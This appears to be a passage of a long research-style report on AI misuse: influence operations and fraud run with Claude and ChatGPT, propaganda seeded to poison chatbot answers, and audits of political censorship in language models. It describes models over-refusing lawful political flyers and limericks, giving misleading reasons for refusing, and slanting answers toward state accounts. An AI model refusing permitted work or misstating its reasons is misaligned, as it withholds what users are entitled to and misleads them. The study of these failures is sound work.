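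The cases lend some support to people who worry most about experts using AI, because they show that scientists in sensitive fields went to some trouble to use these models. They are much weaker evidence about novices. A novice who asks openly for a weapon is easier to catch, since the filter was built for such requests, and Anthropic may not consider a blocked request notable enough to publish. The company also searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to states it considers adversarial, but that search could not have found a lone amateur. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

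A company's safeguards can also reduce its own contribution to a harm without reducing the total harm. Restricting the bird flu researcher to weak models limited what Claude contributed. In the mosquito-borne virus case, however, the platform turned to Anthropic's competitors, so the marginal risk depended on the most permissive capable model its users could find.

Anthropic concludes that filters cannot separate good from bad uses in such technical work, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological capabilities only to users they have checked. This would hinder anonymous resellers. But confirming that a customer is a virologist at a real laboratory would not reveal what the laboratory's government plans to do with the results, which was unclear in most of these cases.

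### MI5's warning and the missing attacks

On 13 October 2026, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in his annual speech on threats to Britain that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will draw on experts in AI security, organised crime and cyberattacks to "separate the bluster from the realities".

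MI5 had said in a speech a year earlier that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, the American broadcaster KION reported. Neither speech gave the number of cases or explained whether AI had helped. A suspect who asks a chatbot about a target may learn nothing that a map would not show, so attempts to use AI do not show that it made terrorists more capable.

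CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes McCallum's concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could gain new abilities unless governments set effective limits on AI. Constantin also quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Anthropic's five cases fit Lentzos's description better, although MI5 may have evidence about amateurs that it cannot publish.

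People have consulted chatbots before conventional attacks. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The case does not show that he needed ChatGPT. Neither Anthropic nor MI5 describes a biological or chemical attack in which AI played a part.

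A few years without such an attack are only weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk, because biological attacks were already very rare. Suppose small groups used to make one serious attempt every 15 years, roughly the rate of the two attempts Bleek counted. If that rate had not changed, the chance of no attempt in the four years since ChatGPT appeared would be about 77 percent. If AI had tripled the rate, the chance would still be about 45 percent.

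### Nine influence operations

The influence operations in Anthropic's report targeted audiences on six continents. The company rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. In Category One, content stays within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

| Who ran it | Recorded output | Reach category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily material for an FM radio station | Four |
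| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, false identities and posts in several languages | Three |
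| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts, videos and impersonation of a real activist | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts, dossiers and testimony for the United Nations | Three |

Publishing more material did not reliably reach more people. The French agency published in about 20 languages and used more than 250 fake X accounts to comment on its articles, but Anthropic found little sign that real people responded. Anthropic caught the operation before it had built an audience, so the low reach may partly reflect the ban. The operator in the Central African Republic received the highest rating. Claude wrote scripts for a radio station that the Wagner Group had created in 2017,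 and the station already had listeners before AI was involved. This is consistent with the history of radio propaganda, in which control of a broadcaster mattered more than a supply of text.

The ratings can also make an operation look more successful than it was. The Bangladeshi operation reached Category Three because videos matching its output appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the accounts that posted them. For the Emirati operation, Anthropic's overview describes testimony delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in the detailed account the company says it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

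Operators' own figures are even less reliable. The Turkish company's software recorded millions of views of a Malaysian official's account, but it could also generate artificial views, and one user requested a million of them for the prime minister's account. Anthropic could not check the figures. They might have misled paying clients, as well as the targeted voters, about the service's reach.

AI saved labour in most of these cases. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the station's staff and recommend whom to dismiss. Claude prepared operating manuals and plans for the Iranian institutions that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. States already had such offices, so here AI mainly reduced the staff needed for an old activity.

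The Bangladeshi case comes closer to showing AI giving more people the means to produce propaganda. One person used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them on YouTube for rural supporters with limited literacy. One person could have written false stories without AI, but probably not this quickly while also producing the videos.

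The people linked to the Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. Impostors have long imitated people their victims trust, but AI made it possible to learn someone's style from thousands of posts and keep replying in it. The operators sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. That is a small audience for propaganda, but a message from a trusted friend may influence each person more than a post from a stranger. Anthropic did not measure what the contacts believed afterwards.

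Claude's refusals changed some of the content but did not stop the campaigns. In the Central African Republic, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have protected someone, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, the operators responded to refusals by agreeing on milder wording, and they kept building the same system.

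### Deceptive conversation on a large scale

Fraud provides the most direct evidence that AI can sustain deceptive conversations with thousands of strangers. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run false profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The personas generated about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per person. The studio also hired people for tasks the AI could not do, such as live video calls.

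This shows that an operator can already run thousands of lasting identities with little human labour, which is one part of the "AI swarm" that Schroeder and colleagues described. It does not show that a swarm could change an election. People on a dating app want to talk to strangers, and the studio's victims spent money to keep talking, whereas a propagandist has to find people equally willing to discuss politics.

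Some propagandists are nevertheless automating the distribution of their posts, which Kapoor and colleagues expected to cost more than writing them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there. The users also invented Americans and Chinese immigrants whose comments were meant to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. If such encouragement works, propagandists can reach the influencer's audience without paying for it.

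### False experts

In OpenAI's other cases from 2026, Russian operators tried to seem credible as well as produce text. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) described banned accounts belonging to a content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts in Israel. According to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026), the campaign relied on AI-written posts and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty", so that visitors to the site would find what looked like research. It used no dramatic deepfakes or viral army of bots.

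Some operators in Anthropic's report used the names or identities of real institutions to appear credible. The Emirati operator created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and published human rights reports under its name. One of the Iranian operations attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including Brookings and RAND. Journalists can guard against this without detecting AI, for instance by asking the named institution whether it made the claim, or by finding out who funds an unfamiliar one.

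### One propaganda site before and after AI

Company reports rarely show what an operation would have achieved without AI. Morgan Wack and co-authors (2025) could make that comparison in *Generative propaganda* because DC Weekly, the Russian-backed site mentioned earlier, was already publishing before it used AI. After it adopted AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them about as persuasive as before.

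This is better evidence of marginal change than a count of AI-written articles because it has a baseline, but it compares only one site at two times. DC Weekly's owners might have increased their budget or ambitions in the same period, so AI may not account for all the extra output. The survey also measured persuasion among people asked to read the articles, whereas on the open internet the site had to attract readers. If it doubled its output and its readers divided their attention among more articles, its total influence might not have changed.

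AI did, however, remove a trade-off between quantity and quality that propagandists might once have faced. Writers who have to produce twice as many articles usually write each one less well. DC Weekly apparently published more without a drop in quality, so a site that can find more readers no longer needs many more writers to serve them.

### Writing for chatbots instead of readers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish enormous amounts of pro-Russian material in many languages but get few visitors. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suggested in 2025 that the network might be aimed mainly at AI, because language models are trained on text from the internet and many chatbots search it before they answer. If a chatbot repeats one of the network's stories, it reaches people who would never have visited the sites and who may trust the chatbot more.

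NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 with false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about 33 percent of their answers. A study of four chatbots later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate, with false claims repeated in about 5 percent of answers. About 8 percent of answers referred to the network, often to warn about it.

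The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard asked about stories it knew the network had promoted, and some of its questions assumed that a story was true or asked for help in spreading it. Such questions are good for finding a weakness, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often ordinary users encounter it. The Harvard study found that chatbots cited the network mostly when asked about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The study attributed this more to gaps in the available information than to successful manipulation of the models.

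A propagandist could exploit such gaps by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has had a reason to discuss. For a few days, a search might find only the false account. To fill the gap, a newspaper would have to publish a correction before knowing whether anyone was interested in the story. Chatbot developers can respond more easily by excluding known propaganda sites from search results. Both studies tested models from 2025, and neither measured whether users believed the answers, so they provide evidence about the possible reach of propaganda but not its effect.

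### Elections in 2024 and after

Simon and Altay concluded that AI mattered much less than traditional influences in the 2024 elections, which took place in dozens of countries and which many people had expected AI to disrupt. They considered a wider range of evidence than OpenAI's October 2024 review, which covered attempts to use the company's models in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. None of those operations went viral, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*, but this finding covers only the reach of operations that OpenAI had caught.

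Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases of AI content they examined from those elections. Some of these were candidates' translated speeches or ordinary campaign advertisements. They also argued that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. A count of political deepfakes can therefore greatly overstate what AI adds to disinformation.

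Covert operators continued to use AI in later elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary vote in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to help produce articles for Russian state media and amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. The same story appeared in several outlets, so that each seemed to confirm the others. One Telegram post that Anthropic could match to Claude's text had about 2,000 views. Other outlets reused similar material, so the total audience was probably larger, but nobody has shown that the material changed votes.

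Campaigns that use AI in openly paid advertising have an advantage over most of the operators Anthropic caught. The French agency, for example, had thousands of articles but hardly any readers. A campaign that buys television time or online placement can reach an audience with a misleading advertisement even if nobody shares it.

Researchers could estimate the effect of such advertisements much as economists estimated the effect of radio. Neighbouring counties in the United States often belong to different television markets, so similar voters on either side of a boundary see different numbers of advertisements. If voting changed more where an AI-generated advertisement ran more often, that would suggest the advertisement had worked, unless the campaign had also sent more canvassers there. To isolate what AI added, researchers would need to compare the AI-generated advertisement with a conventional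 one making the same argument. Ordinary campaign advertising changes few votes in general elections, so a large effect would be likely only if AI-generated advertisements were much more persuasive.

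## Tests for political censorship in AI models

A chatbot can mislead people by omitting facts as well as by repeating false claims. Researchers have tested for such omissions by asking many models the same political questions. Chinese models withhold or distort far more about Chinese politics than other models do. Several American models are also more likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments than democratic ones, even when no law requires it, but nobody has shown that a government made them do so.

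### Three stages of control

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe three stages at which a developer can shape a model's output. The earliest is the choice of training text. Developers remove unwanted pages by blocking certain websites, counting banned words or using another model to recognise a subject. A model trained on no text about a massacre cannot describe it unless someone supplies the facts later. But changing the training text means retraining the model from scratch, which few organisations can afford.

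Next, people or another model following written principles compare possible answers, and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Developers can also train the model to refuse chosen requests. If they hired only annotators loyal to a ruling party, or wrote its doctrine into the principles, the model would come to favour the party's positions. This is much cheaper than changing the training text but less thorough, because the model keeps its underlying knowledge and further training can bring it back.

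The last stage is when people use the model. The operator can add a system prompt (hidden instructions that come before every conversation) and run a separate filter over questions and answers. Both are easy to change. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Such a filter works only on the operator's own service, while a restriction learned in training remains in every copy of the model.

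### China's rules for AI output

China has written political requirements for AI into law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 requires AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. Article 21 penalises violations under existing laws. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

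The regulator reportedly makes each developer prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 requests that the model must refuse. About half of those requests concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The authorities also try to control the training text. In 2023 they blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies were blocking politically sensitive content more accurately.

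These requirements are harder to meet with a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time, than with a search engine, which can remove a list of pages. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove et al., 2026) calls compliance "a unique and complex challenge".

### How an audit works

To test a model for censorship, researchers ask it the same question while changing one feature, such as the country or the language. They repeat each version many times because a model can answer a question once and refuse it the next time. They may also compare models from different companies. The researchers then sort the responses into answers, refusals and distortions, usually using another model, and check a sample by hand.

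A model's refusals to criticise one government are hard to interpret without a comparison to another. A model that refuses 40 percent of requests to criticise China's government and 38 percent of identical requests about France is cautious about politics in general. If it refuses only 2 percent of the requests about France, it treats China differently, though the comparison does not explain why.

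### Flyers and limericks

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) applied this method to ten models from six companies. The Board is an independent body that reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms. It chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each country it named four targets, such as the leader or the government, and used seven requests:

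- a protest flyer criticising the target
- a satirical limerick about it
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether it had done a good job
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether there were good reasons to protest against it
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether to support it
- an argument that violence against it was justified
- a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence

The Board made each request five times in English in March 2026, from an internet address in Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. Models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and non-violent limericks about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that they refused 45 percent of those about China.

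These averages hide large differences between models, as the refusal rates for eight of the ten show:

| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

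GPT-5.2 refused often, but at similar rates for both groups of countries, which looks like general caution. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer and limerick about the permissive countries but refused nearly a third of the requests about the restrictive ones. The two Google models behaved differently from each other, even though they are from the same generation. A developer's nationality therefore explains little of the variation between models in this table.

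The models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes explaining that it would not produce such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Local law does not reliably predict the refusals either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan, although Turkey is classed as restrictive. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, but only 7.5 percent of those about the other four permissive countries. Perhaps the model had learned to treat subjects connected with China as sensitive, regardless of local law.

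The gap did not extend to every kind of request. For both groups of countries, models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time and refused more than 90 percent of requests about violence. But when they did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in a restrictive country than in a permissive one. They mentioned risk in 57 percent of their explanations for that advice when the country was restrictive, compared with 12 percent when it was permissive.

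Concern for the user's safety could also explain some of the refusals to write flyers. The request referred to a protest in, for example, Saudi Arabia, and did not mention that the user was in Australia. Someone who hands out such a flyer in Riyadh could go to prison. Safety is a weaker reason to refuse a limerick, and most of the models that refused more often for restrictive countries did so for limericks as well as flyers, though refusals were more common for flyers.

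The size of the gap is uncertain because the test covered only ten countries. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The Board accessed the models through cloud services with the extra safety filters switched off, so people who use the companies' own apps may get different results. It does not claim to know the cause. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor says he thinks inadequate checks by the companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

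### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. Many of the questions were about dissidents, events censored on social media, or Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. For nearly all the models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

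Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Other answers denied the premise of a question or left out the main point, as when a model discussed internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time. The GPT models' rates of 6 to 10 percent give a rough idea of how often models make ordinary mistakes, which leaves 12 to 16 percentage points of DeepSeek's rate unexplained. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these errors and made DeepSeek look much more open than BaiChuan, which was wrong only about 8 percent of the time.

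Pan and Xu then checked whether Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that neither general weakness nor caution was the main cause. They also note that ChatGLM, which refused least among the four Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version predated the 2023 rules. That fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model is not enough to separate the two explanations.

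A stricter test changes only the place in a request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

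General caution cannot explain a gap of 62 points between otherwise identical requests. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people. They refused 23.6 percent of requests to express support for the government, but 53.7 percent of requests to mobilise people in its support. Studies by King, Pan and Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media were also concerned with organising. But the models went further than those censors, refusing 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

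Three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. The extra refusals therefore did not come from an inability to tell a complaint from a call to gather. Developers may have preferred to block too much because the regulator punishes them for blocking too little. If so, the government loses some complaints that could have warned it about local problems.

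Liu and colleagues also compared whole groups of models, which is the more common approach. They measured how much more often Chinese models refused requests than American ones did, and whether this gap was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. It was an estimated 18.4 points larger, but randomly grouping the eight models would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when they left out two permissive American models. Headlines that compare "Chinese AI" with "Western AI" can therefore depend heavily on which models the researchers chose.

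### From refusal to reframing

When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for answers that give no such warning. It tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, mostly on photographs of politically sensitive subjects. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade". Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

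Four successive models from the Chinese company Alibaba refused less over time but repeated the official account more.

| Model | Refused | Favoured the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A test that counted only refusals would suggest that Alibaba's models had become more open. Software that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would have found only 4.6 percent of the slanted answers.

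Part of the rise may simply be due to longer answers. The typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800, and a longer description has more room for a slanted phrase. The models also differed in size and design, so Yang and colleagues cannot attribute the change to a decision by Alibaba.

Slant is also harder to judge than refusal. Two AI models marked all 21,708 responses, and three human experts marked a sample of 200. The experts agreed almost perfectly on which answers were refusals but much less on which favoured the government. The AI judges found fewer than half of the slanted answers that most of the experts identified, so the true rates of slant are probably higher than those in the table. The AI judges' estimates of how often Chinese models slanted their answers ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 times the rate for non-Chinese models. With only two non-Chinese models for comparison,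 the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues found that censorship also varied with the language of the prompt. When they asked in Chinese, 23 percent of the Chinese models' responses on political topics avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. An English-language audit that counts refusals would miss most of this evasion.

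### Censorship that models inherit

A model can favour a government without being told to, because it learns from text that the government has shaped. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages from more than 700,000 Chinese news items that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

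Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies on other sites, so a developer who blocked every official website would still collect most of the material.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

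Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers to questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose it about half the time. A larger comparison with an AI judge found the same pattern in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and with questions from real users.

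The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Hungary, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the training experiment.

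Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared answers in the simplified characters used in mainland China with answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and found signs of censorship in Western models too. Comparing two scripts of the same language avoids some of the cultural differences between Chinese and English.

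Fortune (2026) notes that neither the *Nature* study nor the Oversight Board's audit shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. China scripted its news for Chinese readers, and developers later collected it because it was free and plentiful. But now that the effect is publicly known, a government could publish text to influence AI models, as researchers suspect the Pravda network of doing.

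### Telling the causes apart

Censorship is deliberate when an authority or owner wants information withheld and the developer complies. It is inherited when the developer trains a model on text that a censor has already shaped. A model is over-cautious when training meant to prevent harm also makes it refuse harmless political requests. All three can produce the same refusal, so researchers need comparisons in which each cause would produce a different result.

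| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the country | Whether a model is cautious about politics generally or about one country | Whether orders, training text or fear for the user's safety caused the difference |
| Change only the language | Whether the effect depends on text in one language | Whether the developer also gave the model different rules for each language |
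| Compare sensitive and ordinary topics | Whether poor general ability is the cause | Who decided which topics were sensitive |
| Train a model on chosen text | Whether that text can cause a slant | How much it affected commercial models |
| Examine laws and company records | Whether someone intended the restriction | How much of the model's behaviour it explains |

Another design removes the possibly harmful part of a request. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, started with provocative political requests, such as asking for ways to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums. They then asked only whether the model could answer questions about the underlying topic. A refusal at this stage withholds no dangerous instructions, so they counted it as censorship. They found that most of the seven models they tested censored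 to some degree. But a developer might train a model to avoid a whole topic to stay out of controversy, and this test would count that as censorship too.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that the Chinese models are deliberately censored. Chinese law requires censorship, the regulator has reported enforcing it, and the refusals concentrate on Chinese politics and collective action. Pan and Xu also found that a model's origin made much more difference than the language of the question. If the effect were inherited only from Chinese text, it should appear mostly in Chinese. Chinese developers do train on the same censored internet, which probably adds to the effect. The evidence does not show how much each cause contributes, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

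Inherited censorship best fits the favourable answers that American models give in Chinese. Their refusals in English are harder to explain. Over-caution seems likely where a model warns about danger to protesters. But the American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment almost never refused the same requests about other countries, so they must have learned something specific about China. The wish to sell in China is a less obvious motive, because the leading American chatbots are not available there.

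Results from small tests can be hard to interpret. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan and found that several Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese. Ko took this as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. But Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so a neutral description of both sides' claims might have failed. With ten questions, changing one judgement moves a model's score by ten percentage points.

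### Are safety methods a censor's toolkit?

Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that these methods are dual-use, like nuclear physics, because nothing in them determines whose intentions a model will follow. Training that makes a model reliably refuse to explain how to build a bomb can make it just as reliably refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Each improvement therefore also helps any government or company that wants to control information. Ball and Hackemann expect the danger to grow as more people get information from a few companies' models. In a survey of six countries, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025.

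Refusing to give weapons instructions is different from refusing to give political facts. The first protects other people's lives and leaves citizens free to argue about their government, while the second withholds what they need for that argument. This distinction is a good answer to the view that all refusals are censorship, but Ball and Hackemann do not hold that view. They want alignment research to continue, partly because criminals and terrorists could misuse models without it. The distinction depends on what a developer chooses to withhold, and the training method does not restrict that choice. China's required refusals reportedly group political criticism with other forbidden content.

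To tell misuse from legitimate use, Ball and Hackemann count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

Refusals to help with weapons pass the human rights test fairly easily, because human rights law allows narrow limits on speech to protect public safety. A legal order to hide criticism of a ruling party fails it. The result is less clear when an American model declines to write a protest flyer, since no state has ordered the refusal and the user can still write the flyer or try another model. The test about powerful actors has a different weakness. Users can rarely see or challenge any of a company's decisions about its model, so the result depends on whether a decision harms them, which people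 will often disagree about.

Ball and Hackemann cite inherited censorship as evidence for their argument about the misuse of alignment methods, but it fits that argument poorly. Llama 2 picked up its slant by learning from scripted news, without anyone misusing an alignment method. Further training might even reduce the slant, so alignment could be part of the remedy in this case.

Ball and Hackemann mention the objection that these methods may add little, since a government can simply ban foreign models, as China does. But people notice a ban, whereas alignment methods allow the quieter friction that Roberts described. A model can answer questions about cooking, code and medicine well while avoiding only a few political subjects. However, Chinese models were already refusing a large share of sensitive questions in 2023, without the newest methods, so holding back future research would do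 little to stop censors.

Ball and Hackemann instead propose outside audits, more disclosure and competition between models. The Oversight Board's results give some support to competition, because two of the ten models it tested did not refuse any request for a flyer or limerick. A user refused by one model could have tried another, but only in a country that allows people to choose between models.

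### Pressure from governments and owners in democracies

Democratic governments also try to influence what models say. Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers. Calvert objects that all but one of the Commission's examples are hypothetical. A rule against hidden slant could protect users, but it would also let officials influence which answers count as distorted.

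American courts would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but the same constitutional protection of speech may allow a private owner to slant one. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok's answers that he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and birth rates, and Grok's tone soon changed. The changes apparently came through the system prompt, as did Grok's unprompted claims about South Africa in May 2025. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler, which shows that a small edit can have unpredictable effects.

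Grok's behaviour fits Ball and Hackemann's test about powerful actors better than most cases do, though Musk announced some of his aims and the public quickly noticed the results. A subtler owner might escape notice for longer. Audits that count refusals would not detect this kind of influence, since Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks. A company's own tests can be just as incomplete. Anthropic reported scoring 94 percent on its own evaluation of political even-handedness, yet Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap between restrictive and permissive countries in the table above.

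## Government use of AI to censor and monitor people

AI lets censors read far more of the posts and messages that people send one another, which contain much of what governments want to suppress and which censoring a chatbot doesn't affect. AI already does much of the online censorship in China, and people working for security services in China, Iran and Mali have used it to monitor citizens and exiles. The available documents usually state the purpose of these systems but rarely show how well they work.

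### From a post to its author

Censoring a platform takes up to five steps. A censor collects posts, detects those that may concern a banned topic, decides which to suppress, removes or hides them, and sometimes identifies who wrote them.

AI does little to help collect text, because platforms already hold their users' posts. It helps more with images, speech and video, which software can convert into text and check. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a tool from the Chinese company Tencent that can also check group chats and announcements inside a company's office software.

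Language models make the most difference to detection. A keyword list misses a post that refers to a banned protest only by its date, but a language model can infer the reference from the rest of the post. But Ryan and colleagues found that machines still can't reliably interpret satire, coded speech or sudden changes in what the authorities consider sensitive.

Chinese companies therefore use both software and people to decide which posts to censor. In a system sold by Baidu, software estimates the probability that a post breaks the rules, then blocks the post, limits its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewers' decisions become training data for the software.

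Software can delete a post within seconds, before many people have seen it. It can also push the post down in search results and feeds, which the author may never notice. Since March 2022, Chinese regulations have required recommendation algorithms to spread "positive energy", which usually means praise for party policies and national achievements.

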